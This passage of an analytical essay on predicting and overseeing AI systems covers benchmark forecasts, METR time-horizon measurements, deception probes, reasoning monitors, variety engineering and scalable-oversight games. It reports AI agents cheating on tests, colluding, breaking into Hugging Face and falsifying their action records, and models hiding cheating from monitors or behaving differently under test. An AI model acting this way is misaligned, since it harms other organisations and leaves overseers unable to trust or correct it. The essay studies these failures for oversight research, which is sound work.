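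Arvan's claim goes further than ordinary doubt about induction, however. He argues that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, because so many more misaligned functions fit the evidence. But the number of possibilities doesn't determine how probable they are. If someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, the first head could come on any of infinitely many tosses, but half the time it comes on the first. There are also infinitely many ways to compute an aligned function, as with the sorting programs, so we could count infinitely many possibilities on both sides.

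A preference for simple programs doesn't establish that misalignment is improbable either. Each misaligned function may have a low probability because it needs an extra condition, such as a date on which to start misbehaving. If each extra bit in a program's description halves its probability, a 20-bit date makes each such program about a million times less likely. But there are about a million different 20-bit dates, so all these programs together may not be improbable.

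### What ten clean periods show

How much a clean record shows depends on what we believed beforehand. Suppose we start with a probability of 0.9 that a system will never deviate from what we want. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that it will deviate at some point, which we could divide up in several ways:

- *Early deviation*: the probability that the system first deviates in period t is 0.1 × 2^−t, so it is 0.05 for the first period, 0.025 for the second, and so on.
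- *Late deviation*: the first deviation is equally likely to come in any of the next 1,000 periods.
- *Hidden condition*: the system deviates only under some condition that our tests never include.

After n clean periods, the early-deviation case leaves a probability of later deviation of

0.1 × 2^−n / (0.9 + 0.1 × 2^−n)

The table gives this and the results for the other two cases.

| Clean periods | Early deviation | Late deviation | Hidden condition |
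|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.0999 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.099 | 0.1 |
| 100 | Practically zero | 0.091 | 0.1 |

In the first case, ten clean periods reduce the risk to about 1 in 9,000, even though infinitely many ways to deviate still fit the record. In the second, they hardly change the risk, because nearly all the possible dates are still to come. In the third, they don't change it at all, because the record would be clean whether or not the system was going to deviate.

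We may not know which case we are in. If we divide the 0.1 equally between early deviation and a hidden condition, ten clean periods reduce the total risk from 0.1 to about 0.053. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the hidden condition, and more testing of the same kind won't reduce that risk.

Tests can reduce the risk from a rare condition if they sometimes include it. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that the system deviates on a kind of task that makes up one in 1,000 of the tasks it will meet. If we test it on a random sample of all the tasks it will meet, that probability falls to about 0.04 after 1,000 clean tests and about 0.0007 after 5,000.

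With an AI system, unlike a bridge, the hidden condition might be that nobody is testing it. A bridge carries a test load the same way as any other load, but a capable AI system might notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Melo and colleagues describe a related possibility, in which a large enough model does what its developers want during training and switches to a different objective once people start using it. If a system can always recognise a test, even a million clean tests leave the probability at 0.1. The overseer would need tests that the system can't tell apart from real use, or evidence that doesn't come from its behaviour.

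### What the weights already settle

Its weights are one possible source of such evidence. Arvan is right that researchers who study a model's internal activity still rely on a finite number of observations. But an overseer who has the weights of a fixed network and the rules for running it has information that determines its output for every input, including inputs nobody has tried. Similarly, someone with a calculator's circuit diagram can work out what it will do with numbers above 57, even if nobody has ever entered any. The hardware might stop following the diagram tomorrow, but the same kind of doubt applies to other physical structures, such as bridges.

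A fixed network therefore computes a definite function, but it is hard to find out what that function implies. To learn whether any small colour picture leads to a harmful output, an overseer would have to try every possible picture, a number with 7,399 digits, or find regularities in the weights that each cover many pictures. Whether researchers can find such regularities is an empirical question about interpretability. An AI agent that keeps notes or goes on learning is even harder to predict, because its behaviour depends on what it will read and remember as well as on its weights.

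## How well real AI systems have been predicted

How well anyone can predict a trained AI system is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tried to answer it in two ways. They have extrapolated from test scores, which requires no knowledge of a system's methods. They have also examined the numbers a system's network computes and the reasoning the system writes before it answers.

### A straight line through the scores

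The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one number called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Thirteen reasoning models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic held the top score in turn up to June 2026. Each scored within about 2.2 points of Epoch's trend line, a difference equal to roughly eight weeks of progress.

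Epoch fitted that line to the same 13 scores, so the close fit is less impressive than a successful forecast would be. A fairer test is to fit a line to only the first six models, ending with GPT-5 in August 2025, and use it to predict the other seven scores.

| Model | Release | Score predicted from the first six | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 152.6 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.2 | 153.1 |
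| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 157.3 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.4 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 160.2 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.0 | 162.5 |

The largest error is 2.3 points, and the prediction for ten months ahead is off by only half a point. This test is slightly generous because it uses the scores as they stood in September 2026, and a forecaster in August 2025 may have had somewhat different ones. Still, that forecaster could have predicted the scores very well by extending a straight line, without knowing how any of the models worked.

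A straight-line forecast made a year earlier would have failed. Before reasoning models, the top score was rising by only about 6 points a year, and extending that trend to June 2026 gives about 144 instead of 162.5. The method behind reasoning models made scores rise faster, and nothing in the earlier scores showed that it would. Epoch AI looked for this change in four measures of capability and found it in the index and some of the others.

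Epoch's trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, and the 90 per cent prediction interval for the next top model is 166 to 176. The interval allows for scatter around the line and uncertainty about its present slope, but not for another invention that changes the slope.

The index is also an average over many tasks. A model that gets better at mathematics and worse at planning could keep the same score, so an overseer with a perfect forecast of the index would still be unsure how the model will do on any particular task.

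### What forecasters expected

People who forecast individual benchmarks have a more mixed record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025. The panel included AI scientists, economists, people from industry and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting other things. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

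The test behind this apparent five-year error was very small. GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems, so each problem was worth nearly seven percentage points. According to a comment on the Institute's post, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, though not all the same one. Together they had solved three, and GPT-5.2 raised the combined total to five. The problems also change each quarter, so a later set could be harder. Even so, the Institute had found the same tendency to underestimate progress in earlier forecasts of three other benchmarks.

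A different group did better. At the end of 2024, the newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people to make forecasts for 2025. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
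|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
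| Americans who call computers and technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and only the one for Cybench was far out. Some forecasters had thought that AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test, so they were partly predicting the companies and not the models. The forecasts about the wider world were worse. Revenue was almost double the median forecast, while public concern was less than a third of it. The forecasters also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. (A 30 per cent chance should come off three times in ten, so that one result doesn't show much.)

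In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to overtake workers by 2030 made forecasts about as accurate as those of respondents who expected it later.

All the benchmark forecasts concern averages. Someone who correctly predicts that a model will fix 81 per cent of the 500 faults in SWE-bench Verified has not predicted which 95 or so it will fail to fix. The average may be enough for a company deciding whether to buy a coding system, but an overseer worried about one fault in a hospital's software needs a prediction about that fault.

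### One model, three measurements

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to the model. The model's *50 per cent time horizon* is how long those people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results (METR 2026).

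| How METR scored runs in which the model cheated | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, which is its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR trusts |

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one such run, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

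The model did exactly the same things in both cases, but the first and third figures differ by a factor of at least 24 because of which methods count. A sorting program that copies the examiner's answer sheet produces the same list as a program that sorts, so a test that checks only the list will score them equally. The copying program will fail on the next list if there is no answer sheet to copy. Predicting later work from a score therefore requires some knowledge of the method behind it.

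A more detailed definition of success can exclude cheating, but only the kinds that the examiner has thought of or can at least recognise on sight. If success means "the work passes the tests, and the hidden answers stay unread", the copying program fails, and we are still judging only results. METR's usual rule amounts to the same thing. METR's lowest figure still counts every undetected cheat as an honest success.

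METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It did conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. The Epoch index agrees, since it puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, just below Claude Fable 5. So in this case the trend across many models and tests was a better guide to one model than a detailed test of that model. (OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

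Time horizons were becoming hard to measure even without cheating. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to find the model's upper limit.

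### From test tasks to real work

The time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the shape of the curve from the data and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Difficulty therefore increases much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. The revised estimates also did better in cross-validation, which tests a model's predictions on data not used to fit it.

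That test used held-out results from the same collection of tasks. Predicting results on another kind of work is a harder test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, included longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. But the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

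This may be because of how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Benchmarks also need checkable answers, so a trend in benchmark scores could overstate progress on tasks that are hard to check.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam tries to measure how much the Epoch index overstates the length of real research tasks that AI models can complete. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often their models succeed at such tasks inside the companies. Naam estimates from these figures that the models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He then estimates the same task lengths from the Epoch index, using a rule of thumb that they double with every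 five points. The index-based estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

These multiples probably exaggerate the problem. METR measures a task's length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and an expert who already knows the software might be up to ten times faster. If the whole factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold. Naam himself raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks, which made the gap smaller. His more worrying claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. If he is right, no fixed correction would turn the benchmark trend into a forecast of real work.

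### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from the AI safety organisation METR and the chief scientist of another, Redwood Research, investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is their report.

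OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, each supposedly isolated from the others. It had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a week. They divided the work among themselves, and some risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

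Somebody could have predicted part of this. Two weeks before, METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, cheated at a high rate. Somebody could safely have predicted that some agents would try to cheat when given an impossible task, but that prediction would not have covered an attack on another company.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she got wrong even after she knew about the attack. She had imagined that a few agents broke out separately, or that a group started from one agent. She had thought that reports of agents leaving notes for one another might be garbled. She hadn't expected the agents to help one another at their own expense, or to try so hard to falsify the records of their actions. She had also assumed that they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks.

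The agents already had a general way to produce the answers. They believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues report that this belief was false. This matters for predicting a system from its goal, as in Vingean uncertainty. A person who knew that the agents wanted to pass, and knew how the scorer worked, would have expected them to submit their answers and stop. That person would also have needed to know about the agents' mistake to foresee the attack.

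The agents' method was also harmful. Most people would want the target set for a software test to exclude a break-in at another company. The method would hardly have mattered if only the scores had counted, and the investigators never saw the agents succeed in fooling the scorer.

Once the attack was under way, the group's behaviour became much easier to predict. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the main message board during that period quickly joined in, so an observer who had watched the first hundred could have made a good guess about the next one. The situation itself was hard to foresee, because no earlier test had included a shared message board with hundreds of agents.

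The incident also damaged the record of past actions that such forecasts rely on. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. All the cases they saw were small, and the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people.

### Predicting from activations

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes while it processes an input. Unlike its weights, they change from one input to the next. A researcher can train a *probe*, usually a weighted sum of activations, to give high values when a model is doing one thing and low values when it is doing another. Researchers judge a probe by how well it works on cases it was not trained on.

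Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, used linear probes to detect deception in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the probes on simple examples, such as responses the model gave when told to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on more realistic situations in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations unrelated to deception, the probes caught between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive responses.

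Unlike a benchmark trend, a probe classifies individual cases, and these probes, trained on artificial examples, also worked in new situations. However, they detected deception in responses the model was giving or had already given, rather than predicting it days ahead.

False alarms can outnumber genuine ones, as they did with the monitor that stopped mostly harmless tasks. At these rates, if one response in 1,000 is deceptive, only about one alarm in 12 is genuine. The false-alarm rate could also be higher when an honest model discusses deception than in ordinary chat. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues thought the probes were promising but not good enough to be a robust defence.

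A probe can work even if nobody understands what it has found. *Sparse autoencoders* were meant to provide more understanding. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something people can name, such as "a request for help with a crime".

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, a 2025 report by a team at Google DeepMind, compared two ways of recognising harmful requests from a model's activations. The tests included kinds of request that had not appeared in training. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar kinds. Probes restricted to a small number of sparse autoencoder features could fit the training examples but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar kinds. The team then gave sparse autoencoders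 a lower priority in its research. The result concerns one application, and it tests whether a method can recognise a request, not whether it can predict the model's response. But it suggests that a description people can read may leave out information that a cruder method would use.

*Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) explains some of the difficulty. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so naming it after one of them is misleading. People also tend to see patterns they expect, and some explanation methods can be manipulated. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers trained a model to base its decisions on a sensitive attribute such as race, and made a popular explanation tool attribute the decisions to something more innocuous, such as age.

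Sengupta and colleagues put more trust in methods that intervene in a model. In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a model on an input it handles correctly and on a corrupted version that it gets wrong, then copies some of the activations from the first run into the second. If the model now gives the correct answer, those activations probably helped to produce it. The method tests a prediction that can fail, so it provides better evidence than a plausible story about what a unit does. But it takes a lot of computing and skilled work, and Sengupta and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was not yet practical for models with hundreds of billions of weights.

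Arvan argues that infinitely many functions fit any finite set of observations, which applies to probes as much as to behaviour. The experiments don't refute this argument, but they show that some regularities in activations extend beyond the cases used to find them, as a forecaster needs, and that others extend less far.

### Predicting from written reasoning

Reasoning models offer an easier source of evidence because they write in something close to ordinary language before they act. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a second model to look for cheating by a reasoning model in coding tasks. This monitor caught 95 per cent of one important class of cheats when it was given the written reasoning, and 60 per cent when it was given only the model's actions.

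They then tried training the reasoning model to avoid thoughts that the monitor would flag. With too much of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it, so the monitor that had worked well before now missed much of the cheating. A monitor that works on one version of a model may therefore not work on the next, even if the tasks stay the same.

The Hugging Face investigation relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts, in which agents often stated openly what they were doing and why. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they thought it would help the group. Many were interested in falsifying the record of their actions but didn't seem interested in falsifying their reasoning, even though a scorer with the whole transcript could have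 read that too.

In this case the reasoning explained the attack afterwards, which is easier than predicting it. An agent's stated interest in tampering was also an imperfect guide to whether it would succeed. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' data expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified commands. If the two figures cover the same agents, nearly two-thirds or more of those who expressed an interest did not successfully falsify anything. An alarm triggered by every such statement would then have wrongly predicted successful tampering for most of the agents it flagged. An overseer might still want the alarm, since an agent that considers falsifying its records is worth stopping whether or not it would have succeeded.

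METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misconduct somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had not trained against the model's written reasoning, and its monitoring had found incidents that it shared with METR. METR argued that if the model had been plotting something worse, OpenAI would probably have noticed that too. This inference is plausible for a model that misbehaves openly, but it assumes that worse misconduct would be about as visible. METR had also seen the model reason about being tested, and OpenAI had reported that the model had tried more than once to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

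METR said that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because a fall in detected misconduct might mean either that a model had become safer or that it had learned to avoid detection. Test results alone can't distinguish the two, and METR thinks that telling them apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. An overseer therefore can't assume that a monitor will catch as much as it did with an earlier model. Someone has to measure the monitor's hit rate again, on cases where the right answer is already known. The change doesn't imply that the model is hiding anything, because reasoning can also become harder to follow when a model leaves steps out.

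## Overseeing a system with more variety than its overseers

When a system has more variety than its overseer, the overseer can reduce the variety it has to deal with or increase its own. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who applied Ashby's law to organisations, called these *attenuation* and *amplification*. *What is variety engineering and why do we need it?* (Schwaninger and Ott, 2023) credits him with the term "variety engineering", which refers to combining the two. In the paper's example, a company in a complicated market can attenuate by serving only part of it, or amplify by hiring more salespeople and gathering better information.

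Each remedy changes a different part of Ashby's bound:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − log₂ k

Attenuation lowers the variety of disturbances or raises k, which lets one response deal with more disturbances. Amplification raises the variety of responses, but the entropy version of the bound implies that this helps only if the overseer has the information to choose among them.

Schwaninger and Ott take an example of attenuation from Beer. A factory draws clean water from a river and discharges dirty water downstream. An inspector would face almost unlimited ways of polluting. If the factory instead has to draw its water from below its own discharge, it will be the first to suffer from its pollution, so it has a reason to keep the river clean. Schwaninger and Ott put the factory's variety at practically infinite before the change and about one afterwards.

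The second figure seems too low. The factory can still pollute in as many ways as before, and the new pipe only removes its reason to pollute in ways that would spoil its own water. If it needs water just for cooling, it can keep discharging a chemical that kills fish but doesn't harm pipes. The pipe reduces the factory's effective variety, but only while its operators care about their water. Schwaninger and Ott present the design as an ideal type that may not work exactly as drawn.

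### Taking away actions

The most direct way to attenuate an AI system is to give it fewer tools and permissions, which lowers the variety of disturbances. Suppose an agent carries out tasks in ten steps and can use any of 20 commands at each step. It has 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 43 bits of variety. With only five commands, it has 5¹⁰, or about 23 bits. This 20-bit reduction doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its commands, so the overseer doesn't need to know its methods.

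This works only if the overseer's list of commands is complete, because an agent searching for a way around a restriction needs only one missing entry. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, found a way to communicate despite their supposed isolation.

Permitted actions can also combine into a forbidden one. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes a company in which agent A may read confidential information about a planned deal and agent B may send messages to the trading desk. A rule that examines one agent and one action at a time can't detect whether B's messages contain what A read. With ten agents that read confidential files and ten that send messages, an overseer has only 20 permissions to approve, but information might leak through any of 100 pairs of agents.

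The company could record where each piece of information came from and trace it from A to B. Janssen accepts that such a record will miss information that survives only inside a model, passes through a summary that omits its sources, or is copied by a person from one screen to another. If the company can do without a connection between the two groups of agents, cutting every link between them would be safer.

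### Checking results instead of methods

An overseer can also ignore the method and check the result. This raises k, because every method that passes the check leads to the same outcome, "acceptable". The check on sorted lists worked this way, and so does checking mathematical proofs. A person or an AI system can write a proof in Lean, a programming language, precisely enough for a small program to verify every step.

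In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Nobody could list all the ways the model might have reached these results, but checking the Lean proofs doesn't require such a list. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians still have to follow those arguments themselves.

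A Lean checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. Suppose someone asks for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, but the file defines a "prime" as any odd number. Every even number from 4 upwards is 1 plus an odd number, so the statement is trivial, and the checker will correctly accept a proof of it. Real mistakes are usually harder to spot. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 is 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different.

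Somebody therefore has to read each statement and the definitions behind it. This usually takes far less work than checking a long proof, but it requires a mathematician who understands the subject. The same gap appears when engineers prove things about software. If they ask only for a proof that a sorting program's output is always in order, a program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement. The missing condition, that the output must contain the same entries as the input, is easy to add, but nobody knows how to write down every condition for "do this job without harming anyone".

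*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for software companies. Machines would do every check they can, so that checking each change takes fewer resources as the number of changes rises. People would make the final decision only when a change alters an earlier decision or an agreement between parts of the system. The proposal assumes that such changes are rare even when the total number of changes is large.

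That may be true, but someone or something has to recognise which changes contain a decision. Suppose agents make 5,000 changes a day, 50 of which contain a decision, and the sorting rule misses a tenth of those 50. The people in charge then see 45 decisions a day, which they can probably manage. The agents make the other five without them, and whether that is acceptable depends on what those five decisions are.

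### Auditing once or watching continuously

An agent that behaved well during an audit may do something new the next day. Janssen argues from Ashby's law that a one-time audit can't be the only oversight for agents that keep choosing new paths, because they will continue to produce new behaviour after the audit ends. Janssen calls the argument "an application, not an information-theoretic proof".

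Suppose an agent independently takes one of eight equally likely paths each day, and the column condition holds. Over 30 days, its choices have 90 bits of entropy. An overseer who sees only the first day's path and then gives the same response for all 30 days can use at most 3 of those bits, so at least 87 bits of uncertainty remain in the outcomes. An overseer who sees the path and responds every day can use all 90.

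The column condition matters here too. If the auditor finds that the agent can send data outside the company and removes its network connection, that one response covers every later day. An audit can therefore be enough when it leads to a permanent barrier against every path. Janssen's argument applies to the risks that no such barrier covers.

Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, similarly concludes that the less predictable a complex system is, the more its controller should rely on feedback and adaptation. Gershenson's example compares traffic lights that adjust themselves to the vehicles with a traditional method that doesn't adapt. The self-adjusting lights performed close to the theoretical best at every traffic density. But a traffic light that reacts late delays drivers by only a few seconds, whereas the overseer of an agent that might delete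 a database has to see the command before it runs.

Continuous monitoring also fails if the record leaves out what the overseer needs to know. An ordinary log might show that an agent sent a message at 14:02 and had permission to do so. Janssen argues that the record must also identify the data as protected and the channel as external if the overseer is to establish whether protected data left the company. It must show who had the authority to intervene, and how much time they had, to establish whether a person could have done so. If a log contains none of this, more entries of the same kind won't help, because they add nothing to the mutual information between the disturbance and the response in the entropy bound.

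Janssen supports this with an argument about four kinds of finding, including those two, but had not yet tested it on people. The planned experiment would give three panels of experts the same cases with different records. One panel would see a plain log, another would also see where the information came from, and the last would also see the legal category of each event. If the first panel did as well as the last, Janssen would accept that the theory was false or trivial.

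### When the reviewers fall behind

Continuous review takes people's time, and at one software company AI systems produced work faster than people could review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it.

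The company reached the target after ten months. By then, around 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was growing. The table applies them to the growth in volume as if both had the same starting date.

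| Type of human review | Out of 100 pull requests at the start | Out of the 310 that replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, and the median reviewer still commented on about three a month, so reviewers had not become less diligent. But the number of pull requests that no human reviewed was about nine times as large as before.

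In Ashby's terms, the disturbances grew and each response was based on less information. If a reviewer approves everything, the approvals carry no information. Some reviewers who approve without comment will have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but the company's records don't show which reviewers did this and which only clicked a button.

### What flat merge and revert rates show

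Code quality did not obviously suffer. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that people merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent according to a footnote. The share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

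These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the extra code had been full of obvious faults, somebody would have had to undo much more of it. They are weaker evidence that the code was as good as before:

- The merge rate depends on the reviewers as well as the code. If reviewers become more lenient, worse code can have the same merge rate.
- A revert happens only after someone notices a fault. A security hole that nobody has found yet doesn't appear in the figures.
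- Neither rate measures how hard the code will be to understand and change in two years' time.
- The label for AI-written changes was not random, and developers may have given AI the safer work.

He and colleagues make most of these points and conclude that they can't rule out lower quality. They also found that reviewers didn't approve AI-written changes without scrutiny. When they compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging.

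This is only one company, and it set no limit on spending on AI tools. Evidence from public projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use and typically a smaller share of those with signs of it, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. For highly automated contributors, termed "fleet operators" in the paper, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Part of that fall comes from changes in which projects were active, since the rate fell only to 40 per cent in a constant panel of projects.

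*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) is more reassuring about the typical project. In the median project, almost no changes were merged without review in any month, whether AI agents or people wrote them. Projects that did skip reviews seemed to do so selectively, merging 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests without review but only 25 per cent of agents' bug fixes. This attenuation is sensible if tests are low-risk, but it could go wrong if agents start to weaken the tests that are supposed to catch their mistakes.

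These results are compatible because a median gives every project equal weight, however active it is. Most projects may review nearly everything while the most automated ones, which produce a great deal of code, review much less.

### AI systems as overseers

If people can't keep up, they can use AI systems to help them. This is amplification, which corresponds to the "gain" in the CASE framework's inequality. But a person who reads only an assistant's summary can't learn more about the system than the summary contains.

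Oversight is harder when the overseer, human or AI, is less capable than the system it oversees. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much this matters. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini", and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ability, measured by Elo ratings based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. They used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general Elo rating is 400 points above the overseer's.

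| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers have to find the one hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge hears two opposing debaters and has to pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor has to spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor has to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate, 51.7 per cent, looks best but is hardly better than tossing a coin. If the two answers are equally likely, a verdict with that accuracy carries less than a thousandth of a bit of information about which one is correct. The trend was more encouraging, because more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

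In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more than the auditors. Engels and colleagues found that stronger attackers were more likely to write a program that still worked, but were no better at hiding their faults. In the games played, even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest auditors, so the estimate of 10 per cent seems to rely on extending the fitted lines well beyond the models tested.

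All four estimates already assume the best use of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. For example, suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game against a system of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point in the game for both roles. Against a system 400 points more capable, the overseer has no advantage and succeeds half the time. With an intermediate system halfway between them, oversight takes two steps, and the overseer in each step has a 200-point advantage.

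| Steps | Advantage in each step | Success in each step | Success in all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are better than one, but adding more makes success less likely because every step has to succeed. The calculation assumes the steps are independent, but if the first overseer wrongly trusts a system that is working against it, that system becomes the next overseer and may approve everything.

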